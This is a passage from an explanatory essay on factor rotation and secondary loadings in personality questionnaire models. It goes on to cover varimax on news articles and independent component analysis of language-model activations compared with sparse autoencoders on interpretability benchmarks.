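For the strict model this is √[3,035 / (395 × 586)] = .114. By convention, values below .05 are good and values above .10 are poor. CFI, the comparative fit index, is the share of a baseline model's excess chi-square that the fitted model removes, where the baseline assumes that no facets correlate. Analysts usually want at least 90%; the strict model removes 63% and the balanced one 92%. SRMR, the standardized root mean square residual, is roughly the typical gap between observed and predicted correlations.

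Freeing the secondary loadings lowered chi-square by 2,505 and added 100 parameters (120 loadings minus the 20 conditions). If the true secondary loadings were all zero, we would expect a drop of about 100. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop this much larger, so the strict model is wrong for these data.

The large secondary loadings don't look like a quirk of one sample, either. Eight of them exceed .30 in absolute value in Beauducel's balanced solution, and all eight reappear with the same sign in the solution that Furnham and colleagues obtained for British men who took the test for a job or a promotion. That analysis used another language and another rotation, geomin, which does not take balance into account.

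| Facet | Own trait | Secondary trait | Germans | British men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry hostility | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | −.34 | −.48 |
| Impulsiveness | Neuroticism | Extraversion | .45 | .40 |
| Impulsiveness | Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −.34 | −.41 |
| Warmth | Extraversion | Agreeableness | .43 | .35 |
| Assertiveness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | −.35 | −.42 |
| Fantasy | Openness | Conscientiousness | −.30 | −.37 |
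| Altruism | Agreeableness | Extraversion | .32 | .55 |
| Deliberation | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | −.38 | −.35 |

Most of these secondary loadings are easy to guess from the names. Warm people are agreeable as well as outgoing, and assertive people are outgoing but less agreeable.

### Secondary loadings that cancel out

The idea of balance comes from Raymond Cattell, who described "buffered scales" in the early 1960s, most fully with Bien Tsujioka in 1964. A psychologist might want to measure sociability but find only items that anxiety also affects. A buffered scale combines items on which anxiety raises the score with items on which it lowers the score, so that its effects cancel out in the total.

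Beauducel turned this into a condition on the loading table. Take a block of k items whose main factor is A, and some other factor B. Write s for an item's salient loading on A and n for its secondary loading on B. The block is balanced with respect to B if

s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + … + s_k n_k = 0.

The weights make the left side equal to the loading on B of a total score, found by multiplying each item in the block by its salient loading and adding the results. Balance therefore means that this total does not load on B. Each block needs one condition for every other factor, so five factors need 5 × 4 = 20 conditions. A table in the strict form meets all of them because every n is zero.

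In the German data, three openness facets load positively on neuroticism (.25 for feelings, .18 for aesthetics, .02 for fantasy) and the other three load negatively (−.29 for actions, −.28 for values, −.13 for ideas). Weighted by the salient loadings, the positive loadings sum to .29 and the negative ones to −.31, so they nearly cancel.

A program could also satisfy the formula by shrinking the salient loadings to zero. Beauducel's main procedure avoids this by first fitting the strict model and using its salient loadings as fixed weights. It then refits repeatedly, each time using the new salient loadings as weights, until they stop changing. He also gives a one-step version that replaces each weight s with s² + 1, which is always at least 1.

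His worked example has 18 items and three factors that correlate at .30.

| Items | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | .60 | .15 | −.15 |
| 4–6 | .60 | −.15 | .15 |
| 7–9 | −.15 | .60 | .15 |
| 10–12 | .15 | .60 | −.15 |
| 13–15 | −.15 | .15 | .60 |
| 16–18 | .15 | −.15 | .60 |

For the first block and factor 2, the condition is 3 × (.60 × .15) + 3 × (.60 × −.15) = .27 − .27 = 0. The other five conditions hold by the same calculation.

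The strict model estimates every salient loading at .595 and every factor correlation at .304, surprisingly close to the true values of .600 and .300. But it predicts a correlation of .11 between any two items in different blocks, whereas the loadings imply .25 for items 1 and 10, .09 for items 1 and 7, and about zero for items 4 and 7. The true correlations also average .11, because balanced secondary loadings cancel out of the averages between blocks. The factor correlations depend mostly on those averages, so the model still estimates them accurately.

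A specification search does worse on the same example. Beauducel started from the strict model and freed the three secondary loadings per factor with the largest expected gains in fit. The resulting model estimated the salient loadings at .77 for items 4–6 and .59 for items 10–12, although the true value is .60 for all of them. It also estimated the correlation between the first two factors at .62 instead of .30. The balanced model recovered the whole table almost exactly.

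Balanced loadings can be large, because the formula limits only their weighted sum. Replacing every .15 in the table with .50 would leave it perfectly balanced. Even with .15, no row contains a zero, so all 18 items break Thurstone's first rule as well as the strict form. Beauducel acknowledges this and attributes the simple structure to the set of items taken together, not to the single item. That is enough for a psychologist who uses only scale totals, but it is little help to someone who wants to know what one facet means. In the balanced solution, impulsiveness loads .451 on neuroticism and .449 on extraversion, so it is not a clean measure of either, even though the loadings in its block cancel out.

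Beauducel expects secondary loadings to cancel in real questionnaires because items consist of language, and words carry side meanings. If these side meanings scatter randomly around the effect of the main trait, some will raise an item's loading on an unwanted factor and others will lower it. The randomness lies in which items a test writer happens to pick, so the same loadings can still recur in a second group of people. But random scatter cancels exactly only in the long run. With six facets and secondary loadings that have a standard deviation of .20, the block average would typically differ from zero by about .08. Exact balance is more believable than exact zeros, but it is still an idealisation.

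### A simulation with known loadings

To measure the effect of wrongly fixing secondary loadings at zero, Beauducel set up 20 population models, each with three factors and six items per factor. The salient loadings were .60 or .80, and the factors were either uncorrelated or correlated at .30. The secondary loadings had an absolute size of 0, .05, .10, .15 or .20, and their positive and negative values cancelled exactly. He drew 1,000 samples from each model at each of three sizes (150, 300 and 900 people) and fitted both the strict and the balanced model to all 60,000 samples.

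When the secondary loadings were zero, the two models recovered the salient loadings about equally well, though the strict model was slightly more precise with 150 people, salient loadings of .60 and correlated factors. As the secondary loadings rose towards .20, the strict model's errors grew in both the salient loadings and the factor correlations, while the balanced model's errors barely changed. The strict model's average RMSEA exceeded .05 in every condition with secondary loadings of .10 or more.

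However, every population in the simulation was either strict or perfectly balanced. The results show the harm from wrongly fixing secondary loadings at zero when those loadings balance, but not how the balanced model performs when they all have the same sign.

### Why the good fit is not evidence of balance

The most striking number in the NEO-PI-R analysis is weaker evidence than it seems. A five-factor model with no restrictions on its loadings, apart from those needed to fix the axes, also has 295 degrees of freedom. Furnham and colleagues fitted that model to their British data, with no balance condition, and got an RMSEA of .06, a CFI of .91 and an SRMR of .03 for both men and women, almost the same as Beauducel's figures. His 20 conditions only fix the 20 degrees of freedom in rotating five correlated axes, so they choose a rotation without changing the fit.

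The weighted sums form a table M, with a row for each block and a column for each factor. Balance requires every off-diagonal entry of M to be zero. If M has an inverse, multiplying the loading table by that inverse achieves this for any loadings. The factors then need rescaling and new correlations, but the predicted covariances don't change.

The following invented example has four items, two uncorrelated factors, and secondary loadings that are clearly unbalanced because they are all positive. The weights are equal to keep the arithmetic short.

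| Item | Before (factors uncorrelated) | After (factors correlate at .60) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .60, .30 | .59, .12 |
| 2 | .60, .10 | .67, −.12 |
| 3 | .10, .60 | −.12, .67 |
| 4 | .30, .60 | .12, .59 |

Both versions predict the same correlations, for example .24 between items 1 and 3. The second is perfectly balanced because the factor correlation, which rose from zero to .60, now accounts for the imbalance.

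So the statistic of 925 on 295 degrees of freedom supports non-zero secondary loadings, but it would be the same whether or not those loadings balance. Beauducel notes that the balance condition becomes a testable hypothesis only when the analyst fixes the factor correlations. In the 18-item example he fixed them at the strict model's .304, which made the condition testable, and the SRMR rose from .002 to .139 when he deliberately put items under the wrong constraints. For the NEO-PI-R he left the correlations free.

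Fixing the ten correlations would have given the balanced model 305 degrees of freedom and ten restrictions that the data could contradict. It would also have made the fit somewhat worse, because the free estimates differed from the strict ones (the correlation between neuroticism and extraversion, for instance, was −.37 rather than −.45). A bad fit could then have come from the balance constraint, the ten chosen values, or both. A balance constraint in a sparse autoencoder can likewise be tested only if something else fixes the axes.

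The balanced solution's remaining advantage is that it is easy to read. All 30 facets have their largest loading on the intended trait. In the specification search, assertiveness and excitement seeking loaded more heavily on agreeableness than on extraversion, and in the British geomin solution impulsiveness, assertiveness and openness to feelings had their largest loadings on the wrong trait. The balanced solution's match with the intended traits is convenient but weak evidence about personality, because the balance conditions take the intended blocks as given and so favor a solution that matches them. Impulsiveness also had its largest loading on neuroticism by a margin of only .002.

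### Other ways to relax the zeros

Exploratory structural equation modelling (ESEM), which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2009, removes the zero constraints, so every item may load on every factor. The analyst rotates the result as in ordinary exploratory analysis. Unlike older exploratory programs, ESEM also supplies standard errors, the usual fit indices, and tests of whether the loadings are the same in different groups. Furnham and colleagues used this method. Herbert Marsh and colleagues argued for it in *A new look at the big five factor structure* (2010), using data from 3,390 people who had taken the NEO-FFI, a 60-item short form of the questionnaire. ESEM fitted the data better than the strict model and gave clearly less correlated factors.

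*Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling*, a tutorial on the method, reports that Marsh's group regards ESEM as fundamentally confirmatory because the analyst can rotate towards a target with zeros in the expected places. Beauducel objects that every rotation fits equally well, so the data can't count against the target. He is right, but the objection applies just as much to his own balanced model when the factor correlations are free.

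A Bayesian approach offers a compromise between fixing secondary loadings at zero and estimating them freely. It gives each loading a prior, which is a probability distribution that states which values are plausible before seeing the data. Muthén and Asparouhov argue in *Bayesian SEM* (2011) that fixing a loading at zero amounts to using a prior with zero variance. They instead use a normal prior with a mean of zero and a variance of .01, which places 95% of the probability between −.20 and .20. The data can then move the estimate of a secondary loading away from zero, but the prior keeps it closer to zero than the data alone would.

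They tried this on a classic data set from 1939, in which pupils at two schools took 19 tests of spatial ability, verbal ability, speed and memory. They measured fit by the share of simulated data sets that fit the model worse than the real data do, which is around .5 for an excellent model and close to zero for a bad one. At the first school, with 145 pupils, the strict model scored .006 and the model with small-variance priors scored .361. At the second, with 156 pupils, the scores were .000 and .162. The model with small-variance priors also gave fewer statistically significant secondary loadings than free rotation did, with two instead of six at one school and one instead of nine at the other.

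The priors work well if the true secondary loadings are small. When Muthén and Asparouhov simulated data with secondary loadings of .30, the method estimated them at only .14 to .21, depending on the sample size. It still flagged them reliably with 200 people or more, and Muthén and Asparouhov recommend freeing the flagged loadings. Many of the NEO-PI-R's secondary loadings would need to be freed. For example, impulsiveness's loading of .45 on extraversion is more than four standard deviations from zero under the usual prior. *A Comparison of CFA, ESEM, and BSEM in Test Structure Analysis* (2019) ranked the Bayesian model first in its simulations, provided its priors were correct, followed by ESEM and then the strict model. A correct prior mean mattered more than a correct prior variance.

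Newer Bayesian work restricts the number of secondary loadings instead of their size. *Graph-Guided Bayesian Factor Analysis* (2026) includes a version for tables in which each variable has at most one secondary loading and many have none. On simulated data of that kind, this version gave the sparsest loading table without losing accuracy in the covariances. However, its default intervals around the real secondary loadings are too narrow. Averaging over resampled data finds more of those loadings but also produces more false ones.

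Beauducel later treated balance explicitly as a rotation, in a paper with Hilger called *Robust oblique Target-rotation for small samples* (2023). They first rotate the axes roughly towards the strict pattern. They then average the loadings within each block, weighting by the salient ones, which reduces the table to one row per block. Finally, they find the change of axes that brings this small table closest to one with zeros off the diagonal, and apply it to the full loading table.

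Beauducel and Hilger's example shows how block-mean rotation differs from ordinary target rotation, which is meant to make each secondary loading small on its own. They start with 18 items with salient loadings of .50, secondary loadings of .20 and −.20 that cancel, and three uncorrelated factors. Block-mean rotation leaves this solution unchanged. Ordinary target rotation changes the secondary loadings to .25 and −.11 and makes every pair of factors correlate at −.22, because this reduces the sum of the squared secondary loadings from .080 (.20² + .20²) to about .075 (.25² + .11²). Both solutions fit equally well, and they call the choice between them a matter of theoretical preference.

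The stronger argument for averaging is stability. Across 480 simulated conditions with 1,000 samples each, block-mean rotation generally came closer to the true factor correlations than ordinary target rotation did, especially with small samples and many factors. Its estimates could still be far too low. With 12 factors, 100 people, salient loadings around .50 and true correlations of .50, ordinary target rotation estimated the correlations at about zero on average, and block-mean rotation at a little over .20. When 19,700 answers to a Big Five questionnaire were split into groups of 100, each group's factor correlations typically differed from those of the full sample by .25 with ordinary target rotation and .15 with block-mean rotation. The loadings differed by .18 and .16, a much smaller gain.

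| Method | What it assumes about secondary loadings | Can poor fit count against the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent clusters | All are zero | Yes |
| ESEM | Nothing, until the analyst picks a rotation | No |
| Small-variance priors | Each is probably within ±.20 | Yes, if the priors are tight enough |
| Balance, factor correlations free | They cancel over each block | No |
| Balance, factor correlations fixed | They cancel over each block | Yes, together with the fixed correlations |
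| Block-mean rotation | They average out over each block | No |

### False zeros and factor correlations

In the word-problems example, a false zero raised the correlation between two factors, and strict models of real data usually give higher factor correlations too. In *Exploratory Structural Equation Modeling of Personality Data*, Booth and Hughes (2014) reviewed 14 studies that allowed a comparison between strict models and ESEM. In every study that reported factor correlations, both the average and the largest correlation were higher in the strict model. Their own two samples showed the same pattern, as did *Development of a revised version of the transdiagnostic skills scale (T2S-R)*, a study of a coping skills questionnaire.

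| Questionnaire | Measure | Strict model | Secondary loadings free |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-FFI | Mean absolute factor correlation | .25 | .11 |
| Big Five Inventory | Mean absolute factor correlation | .25 | .14 |
| NEO-PI-R, Germans | Mean absolute factor correlation | .22 | .16 (balanced) |
| Coping skills (T2S-R) | Range of factor correlations | .32 to .72 | .24 to .59 |

Shrinking the secondary loadings towards zero raises the estimated factor correlations, much as fixing them at zero does. In the 1939 data from the first school, the average factor correlation was .37 under free rotation and .51 with the small-variance priors. In Muthén and Asparouhov's simulation with secondary loadings of .30, the true correlation was .50 and the estimate was about .56.

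The error in a strict model's factor correlations depends heavily on the signs of the secondary loadings. In the 18-item example, the secondary loadings cancel, and the correlations are off by only .004. In the four-item example, the secondary loadings are all positive, and a strict model would estimate the correlation at about .6 when it is really zero. The best argument for a balanced test is that even an analyst who wrongly assumes zero secondary loadings will get the relations between the factors nearly right.

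Inflated correlations between traits can also create second-order factors. Some personality psychologists reduce the five traits to two such factors, called alpha and beta. Furnham and colleagues found both when they analysed trait scores from the strict model, but the two-factor model had no admissible solution when they used scores from ESEM. They suspect that the broad factors are by-products of the missing secondary loadings. *Are Higher-Order Constructs in Evolutionary Psychology Attributable to Omitted Cross-Loading Bias?* examines the same possibility in another field. One failed estimation is weak evidence that alpha and beta don't exist, but it is a good reason to distrust them when they come from a model with a CFI of .63.

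Calling the higher factor correlation "inflated" assumes that the lower one is correct. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true correlation, and a free rotation produces a lower one partly by using axes that allow larger secondary loadings. Booth and Hughes argue that a secondary loading should be preferred to a somewhat higher factor correlation only if the loading is meaningful.

### The case for the strict model

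Booth and Hughes agree that strict models do not fit personality questionnaires, but they question whether this matters much. They gave one sample the NEO-FFI and another the Big Five Inventory, and estimated everyone's trait scores with both the strict model and ESEM. The two sets of scores correlated between .91 and .99, and they predicted emotional intelligence, creativity, depression and anxiety almost equally well. Furnham and colleagues had found much the same with the longer questionnaire, where the correlations were .92 or more for four traits and .80 for agreeableness. Someone who only wants to rank job applicants on conscientiousness can therefore add up the six facet scores without deciding which model is right.

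They add that ESEM, which frees the loadings, also missed the usual cut-offs for good fit on their item-level data. On two common indices that penalise extra parameters, ESEM scored better on the AIC and the strict model scored better on the BIC, which has the heavier penalty. Of the 14 earlier studies, five found a good fit with both methods, and only three found a poor fit with the strict model but a good one with ESEM.

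The BIC argument does not carry over to Beauducel's data. The BIC penalty for each parameter is the logarithm of the sample size, or about 6.4 for 587 people. The balanced model's 100 extra parameters therefore add about 640 to the penalty, but they lowered chi-square by 2,505. By the same rough calculation, the specification search beats the balanced model, since its 51 fewer parameters reduce the penalty by 325 and raise chi-square by only 100. But the search picked its 49 loadings by looking at the data, and the BIC does not penalize that. Counting parameters is also a crude measure of flexibility, as Bonifay, Cai and colleagues point out in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*.

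A more serious objection is that secondary loadings may not be the reason the strict model fits badly. If two items share a phrase or a minor theme, their residuals, the parts the factors don't explain, will correlate. The factor model assumes they don't, and freeing the secondary loadings can make up for some of the resulting misfit. Muthén and Asparouhov found an example in a 15-item Big Five questionnaire from a British household survey. The strict model had a CFI of about .80 for both sexes. Free rotation improved the fit but did not recover agreeableness and conscientiousness as intended. When they instead allowed small correlations between the residuals, all five traits came out as intended, with every secondary loading below .05.

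That explanation suits short questionnaires with three items per trait better than it suits the NEO-PI-R. Each NEO-PI-R facet adds up eight questions, which dilutes the effect of any one question's wording, and wording effects would hardly produce the same eight large loadings in both German and English. They may well explain some of Beauducel's smaller loadings, but almost certainly not the loading of warmth on agreeableness.

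Booth and Hughes also tested an intermediate model. Their two methods differed most on agreeableness, so they added just four secondary loadings to the strict model, each for an item whose content plainly touches on agreeableness, such as getting angry at how people treat you. The correlation between the two sets of agreeableness scores rose from .91 to .95, and the methods' results for a link with creativity, which had differed, now matched. The overall fit barely improved. The revised model is no longer an independent-clusters model, but as they note, it still has simple structure in Thurstone's sense.

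## Rotation applied to news articles and to language-model activations

Most of the rotation methods described so far work from correlations, which stay the same when the axes turn. In 1956 the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed that the rest of the data does not help choose a rotation either if, as is commonly assumed, the factors and errors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve). Means and covariances fully determine a Gaussian distribution, so two rotations that predict the same covariances also predict the same distribution of scores, and testing more people cannot distinguish them.

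*From Directions to Regions* (2026) raises the same problem for factor models fitted to language-model activations.

Rohe and Zeng answered the objection in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* by dropping the Gaussian assumption. They rely on James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that if independent variables have a joint distribution that stays the same under every rotation, they must be Gaussian. The joint distribution of independent factors that are not Gaussian therefore contains some information about where their axes lie.

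Suppose two independent factors are each on (1) for 10% of people and off (0) for the rest. Then 81% of people have neither, 9% have only the first, 9% have only the second and 1% have both. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new scores

u = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and v = (f₂ − f₁)/√2.

The variables u and v are still uncorrelated, so a method that uses only correlations cannot rule them out. But they are not independent, because v is zero whenever u is zero. If f₁ and f₂ were Gaussian with equal variances, u and v would also be independent, and the turned axes would look as good as the original ones.

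### Kurtosis and zeros

Varimax can detect this difference if the analyst applies it to the factor scores instead of the loadings. Once every column of scores has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the varimax score rises and falls with the sum of the columns' kurtosis. For a variable X with mean m, the kurtosis is

[average of (X − m)⁴] / [average of (X − m)²]².

Every Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value indicates heavy tails, meaning rare, large deviations account for much of the variation.

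The factor that is on 10% of the time has a mean of .1, so it deviates from its mean by .9 in 10% of cases and by −.1 in the other 90%. Its variance is .1 × .81 + .9 × .01 = .09, and the average fourth power of its deviations is .1 × .6561 + .9 × .0001 = .0657. Its kurtosis is .0657/.09² = 8.1. In general, an on-off variable that is on a share p of the time has a kurtosis of 1/[p(1 − p)] − 3, which is only 2.3 when p is 25%.

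Mixing independent factors brings the kurtosis closer to 3. If two factors have equal variances and the same kurtosis κ, an axis at an angle θ to one of them has a kurtosis of 3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). The sum cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ is 1 on the true axes and ½ at 45 degrees.

| Two independent factors | Kurtosis on the true axes | Kurtosis after a 45-degree turn | Axes with the best varimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
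| On 10% of the time | 8.1 | 5.6 | True |
| On 25% of the time | 2.3 | 2.7 | Turned |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | No preference |

Varimax thus recovers on-off factors that are on less than 21% or more than 79% of the time, and it picks the worst possible axes for those in between. This is a fault of varimax, because factors that are on 25% of the time are still not Gaussian, and choosing the axes with the lowest kurtosis would find them. Rohe and Zeng point out that rotations from independent component analysis, a related family of methods, avoid the restriction.

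Their link to Thurstone is a theorem that any variable that equals zero more than 5/6 of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3, provided its fourth moment is finite. A researcher who checks that a column of scores is mostly zeros is therefore also checking a condition under which varimax works. The zeros need not be exact, because another of their results implies that the factor that is on 10% of the time keeps a kurtosis above 3 even after someone adds independent noise with up to 64% of its variance.

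### Identified factors with several loadings per variable

Rohe and Zeng place all their main conditions on the factor scores. The rows of the score table must be independent draws from one distribution, the factors must be independent of one another, and each must have a kurtosis above 3. They also set each variance to 1, which only fixes the units. Under these conditions the true axes maximise the expected varimax score, up to the order and signs of the factors. The loadings must be distinct enough to distinguish the factors, but they need not contain any zeros.

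For example, suppose an analyst observes the variables u and v, and the hidden factors are f₁ and f₂. Each variable then loads .71 in absolute value on both factors. Because u and v are uncorrelated, an independent-clusters model with one factor for u and another for v fits perfectly. Rotating the loadings towards simplicity leads to this model, but its factors are not f₁ and f₂. Varimax on the scores finds f₁ and f₂ because their kurtosis is 8.1, while that of u and v is only 5.6.

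When the strict form applies to the scores, every person has exactly one active factor. The factors then cannot be independent, because if one is on, the others must be off. Rohe and Zeng needed a separate result for this case, in which the analyst does not subtract the means as usual. Topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of topics whose shares add up to 1, break independence in a similar way, since a larger share for one topic leaves less for the rest. Rohe and Zeng restore independence by letting document length vary more, so that the total amounts of each topic become independent even though the shares are not.

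### Streaks in 300,000 news articles

Thurstone had a visual test instead of a theorem of this kind. After rotating, he plotted the loadings for every pair of factors and looked for points concentrated in two streaks from the origin along the axes. He distrusted a round cloud, which "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Independent Gaussian variables with equal variances produce a round cloud, so his test amounts to a check that the data are not Gaussian.

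Rohe and Zeng made such plots for 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Their table has a row for each article and a column for each of 102,660 words, with a 1 where the article contains the word and a 0 elsewhere. They rescaled the table because some articles and words have totals thousands of times larger than others, and they subtracted row and column means. They then computed 50 principal components, which are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. They discarded twelve components dominated by a few unusual articles. The strength of the remaining components dropped sharply after the eighth, so they kept eight and rotated the articles' scores with varimax.

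Before rotation, the plots show streaks at various angles to the axes. Afterwards, the streaks line up with the axes, so an article far out on one factor tends to be near zero on the others. On a 2017 laptop, the full run with 50 components took about two minutes, and repeating the rotation with eight components took about two seconds.

The plots somewhat overstate the pattern because each shows a sample of 5,000 articles, chosen with probability proportional to their distance from the origin. Articles at the ends of the streaks are therefore overrepresented relative to those near the middle. The streaks also show only that the articles tend to lie along particular axes, not that an editor would recognise the eight factors as topics or that eight is the right number.

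The theory does not guarantee this result either. To prove that the estimates converge on the true scores, Rohe and Zeng assume that the typical number of ones in each row grows at least as fast as (log n)^11.1, up to a constant. For n = 300,000 articles, that expression is more than a trillion, while the table has only 102,660 columns. Their proof therefore describes the limit of ever larger tables, and the evidence for this table comes from the plots.

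### Independent component analysis of language models

Independent component analysis (ICA) applies the same idea directly by searching for the rotation whose scores are furthest from Gaussian. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) and Musil and Mareček (2024) had already used it on word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent single words. ICA had a poor reputation for analyzing language-model activations, partly because of comparisons like the one in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, where an automatic system explained between 40 and 150 features from each of several methods, including ICA.

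Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that standard software was much of the problem. They fitted ICA to three small language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected activations at one million randomly chosen tokens, each computed with the preceding text as context. The procedure has five steps.

1. Scale every activation to length 1, so that a few tokens with enormous activations do not dominate.
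2. Subtract the mean and "whiten" the result, which means rescaling it so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two perpendicular directions correlate. Only a rotation is now left to choose.
3. Start from some rotation and adjust all the axes together, moving their scores further from Gaussian and keeping the axes at right angles.
4. Repeat until the axes stop moving. If a few never settle, accept the layer once 95% have, and flag the rest as unstable.
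5. If even that fails, halve the number of axes and start again.

Step 3 measures distance from Gaussian by the average of log cosh(s) over the scores s, instead of the fourth power that varimax uses. A single score ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10,000 to a sum of fourth powers but only about 9.3 to a sum of log cosh values, so outliers have far less influence.

On GPT-2 Small, ICA converged in only two of the twelve layers when run on a million raw activations with the usual stopping rule. Scaling the activations raised this to eight layers, and the 95% rule raised it to ten. A million activations is a small amount of data compared with the 4 to 16 billion tokens used for each autoencoder in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2.

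The result is a mean plus a weighted sum of directions, which is nearly the same form as a sparse autoencoder. But each component has a score on every token, and the score can be negative. A component's positive and negative sides can respond to different things, so Liu and Han label them separately. In a features-by-concepts table, such a component would have two large loadings unless each side had its own row.

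They also measured the kurtosis of activations along different kinds of direction. Activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, had clearly heavier tails along the directions of public sparse autoencoders, and had the heaviest tails along the independent components. The result for independent components mostly confirms that the search worked, since it selects for non-Gaussian directions and heavy tails are one form of non-Gaussianity. The autoencoder result is more informative because autoencoder training does not directly reward kurtosis, so two different objectives lead to heavy-tailed directions.

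### Labels from human readers

Liu and Han tested whether people could interpret the components by drawing 50 at random from each model, excluding those that had not settled. An annotator read the passages where a component scored highest, proposed a short label, and tested it on new sentences. For example, a GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.7 (the sign is arbitrary) on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball" and only +1.5 when "through" replaced it. A component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 in advice about when to fight a dragon and 0.2 in a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

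The annotators found a label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127. A second expert wrote new test sentences for those 127 and judged 121 labels supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. These rates are high, but the second expert saw the labels before testing them and did not check the lower-confidence ones. Nobody labelled autoencoder features or random directions by the same procedure, so the audit cannot show that ICA components are easier to interpret.

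The labels range from single words to broad themes. To measure this range, Liu and Han cut off the preceding text and counted how many tokens, up to and including the one in question, were enough to restore the component's response. They report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

| Working label | Model | Excess kurtosis | Average tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After | GPT-2 Small | 298 | 1.0 |
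| Gaming language | GPT-2 Small | 31 | 3.2 |
| Study protocol | Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 46 | 3.5 |
| Accusation of bad behavior | Gemma 2 2B | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refers back to one of two alternatives | Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 8.6 |

In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −.41 and −.50. A search for extreme kurtosis therefore tends to find detectors for particular words, which are also the easiest components to label. Components that respond to themes and constructions would tell a researcher more about how a model processes text, but their distributions are closer to Gaussian, which makes them harder for ICA to find.

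The components also give real examples of why one active feature per token describes language poorly. In Qwen's word embeddings, "queen" scores high on components labelled "royal", "woman, female" and "letter Q". In a sentence about a traveler stopping at a bank, GPT-2 represents "bank" with components for finance, buildings and words that follow "the". A table of words by components is still simple in Thurstone's sense if most words score near zero on most components.

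### Probing and perturbation tests

Labels depend on human judgement, so Liu and Han also ran two tests from *SAEBench*, a standard benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built it from eight measures of sparse autoencoder quality and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders.

Sparse probing asks how much of a concept a few features can capture. It consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes someone in a given profession, whether a review is positive, or which language a text is in. For each task, the test proceeds as follows:

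1. Run 4,000 training texts through the model and average each feature's strength over the tokens of each text.
2. Select the k features whose averages differ most between the "yes" and "no" texts, with k equal to 1, 2 or 5.
3. Train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on those k numbers, and measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

In the features-by-concepts table, high accuracy with k = 1 means that some feature has a large loading on the concept. The test doesn't measure what else the feature responds to, so the feature may also have loadings on other concepts.

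Targeted probe perturbation does ask about side effects. Karvonen and colleagues take several classes, such as five professions, and train a separate probe on the model's activations for each. They identify the features most important to one class, set them to zero, rebuild the activations and measure all the probes again. The score is

(average loss of accuracy for the targeted class) − (average loss for the other classes).

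If removing the "dentist" features lowered the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points each, the score for that class would be .18. Features that mix dentists with architects would lower the score, because removing them would make both probes less accurate. The test removes between 5 and 500 features at a time.

Both tests assume non-negative features, so Liu and Han split each component into separate positive and negative features. In sparse probing, ICA was competitive with the public autoencoders on all three models, despite having far fewer features. It consistently beat principal components and ITDA, a dictionary method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer it also beat smaller autoencoder dictionaries, so having fewer features to choose from does not fully explain its good result.

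The comparison with principal components is the most informative about rotation. Equal numbers of principal and independent components of the same activations span the same space, and after whitening the two sets differ only by a rotation. A probe that can use all the components could therefore do equally well with either set. When it can use only a few, most of ICA's advantage must come from the directions of its axes, though differences in scaling may contribute. The result is good evidence that some rotations put recognisable concepts on fewer axes than others.

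In the perturbation test, which left out principal components, ICA beat the public autoencoders when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of features. The autoencoders matched or overtook it when more features were removed. The project page, *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, attributes this to the small size of the ICA basis. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so ICA gives at most 1,536 features, even counting both sides of each component. Removing 500 of them removes at least about a third of the representation, while 500 features are less than 2% of a dictionary with 30,000.

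There are good reasons not to rely on the perturbation result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the benchmark five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | .722 | .009 | .035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | .852 | .003 | .012 |
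| Perturbation, 50 features removed | .094 | .021 | .083 |
| Perturbation, 500 features removed | .345 | .010 | .039 |

With 50 features removed, two autoencoders' scores would need to differ by almost as much as the average score before one run of each was enough to tell them apart. With 500 removed, scores fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training makes them worse. Chanin concludes that nobody should use the perturbation test to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Liu and Han cite this audit and treat their own perturbation scores as one diagnostic among several. Averaging over layers and data sets reduces the noise in those scores somewhat, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The probing result is much more reliable than the perturbation scores.

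Chanin's probing results, which also bear on the strict form, show that the same autoencoder reached 72% accuracy with one feature per concept and 85% with five. A probe with more inputs usually does somewhat better, but a gain of 13 points suggests that, for many of these concepts, no single feature carries all the information that five carry together.

### Agreement with dictionary features

If ICA and sparse autoencoders both recovered the model's true axes, they would find the same ones. Liu and Han compared each component with the closest feature direction in a public dictionary, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same line, 0 for perpendicular directions). Among the 50 audited GPT-2 components, the cosines ranged from .10 to .75, with a median of .44. They ranged from .09 to .73 for Gemma, with a median of .43, and from .08 to .68 for Qwen, with a median of .42.

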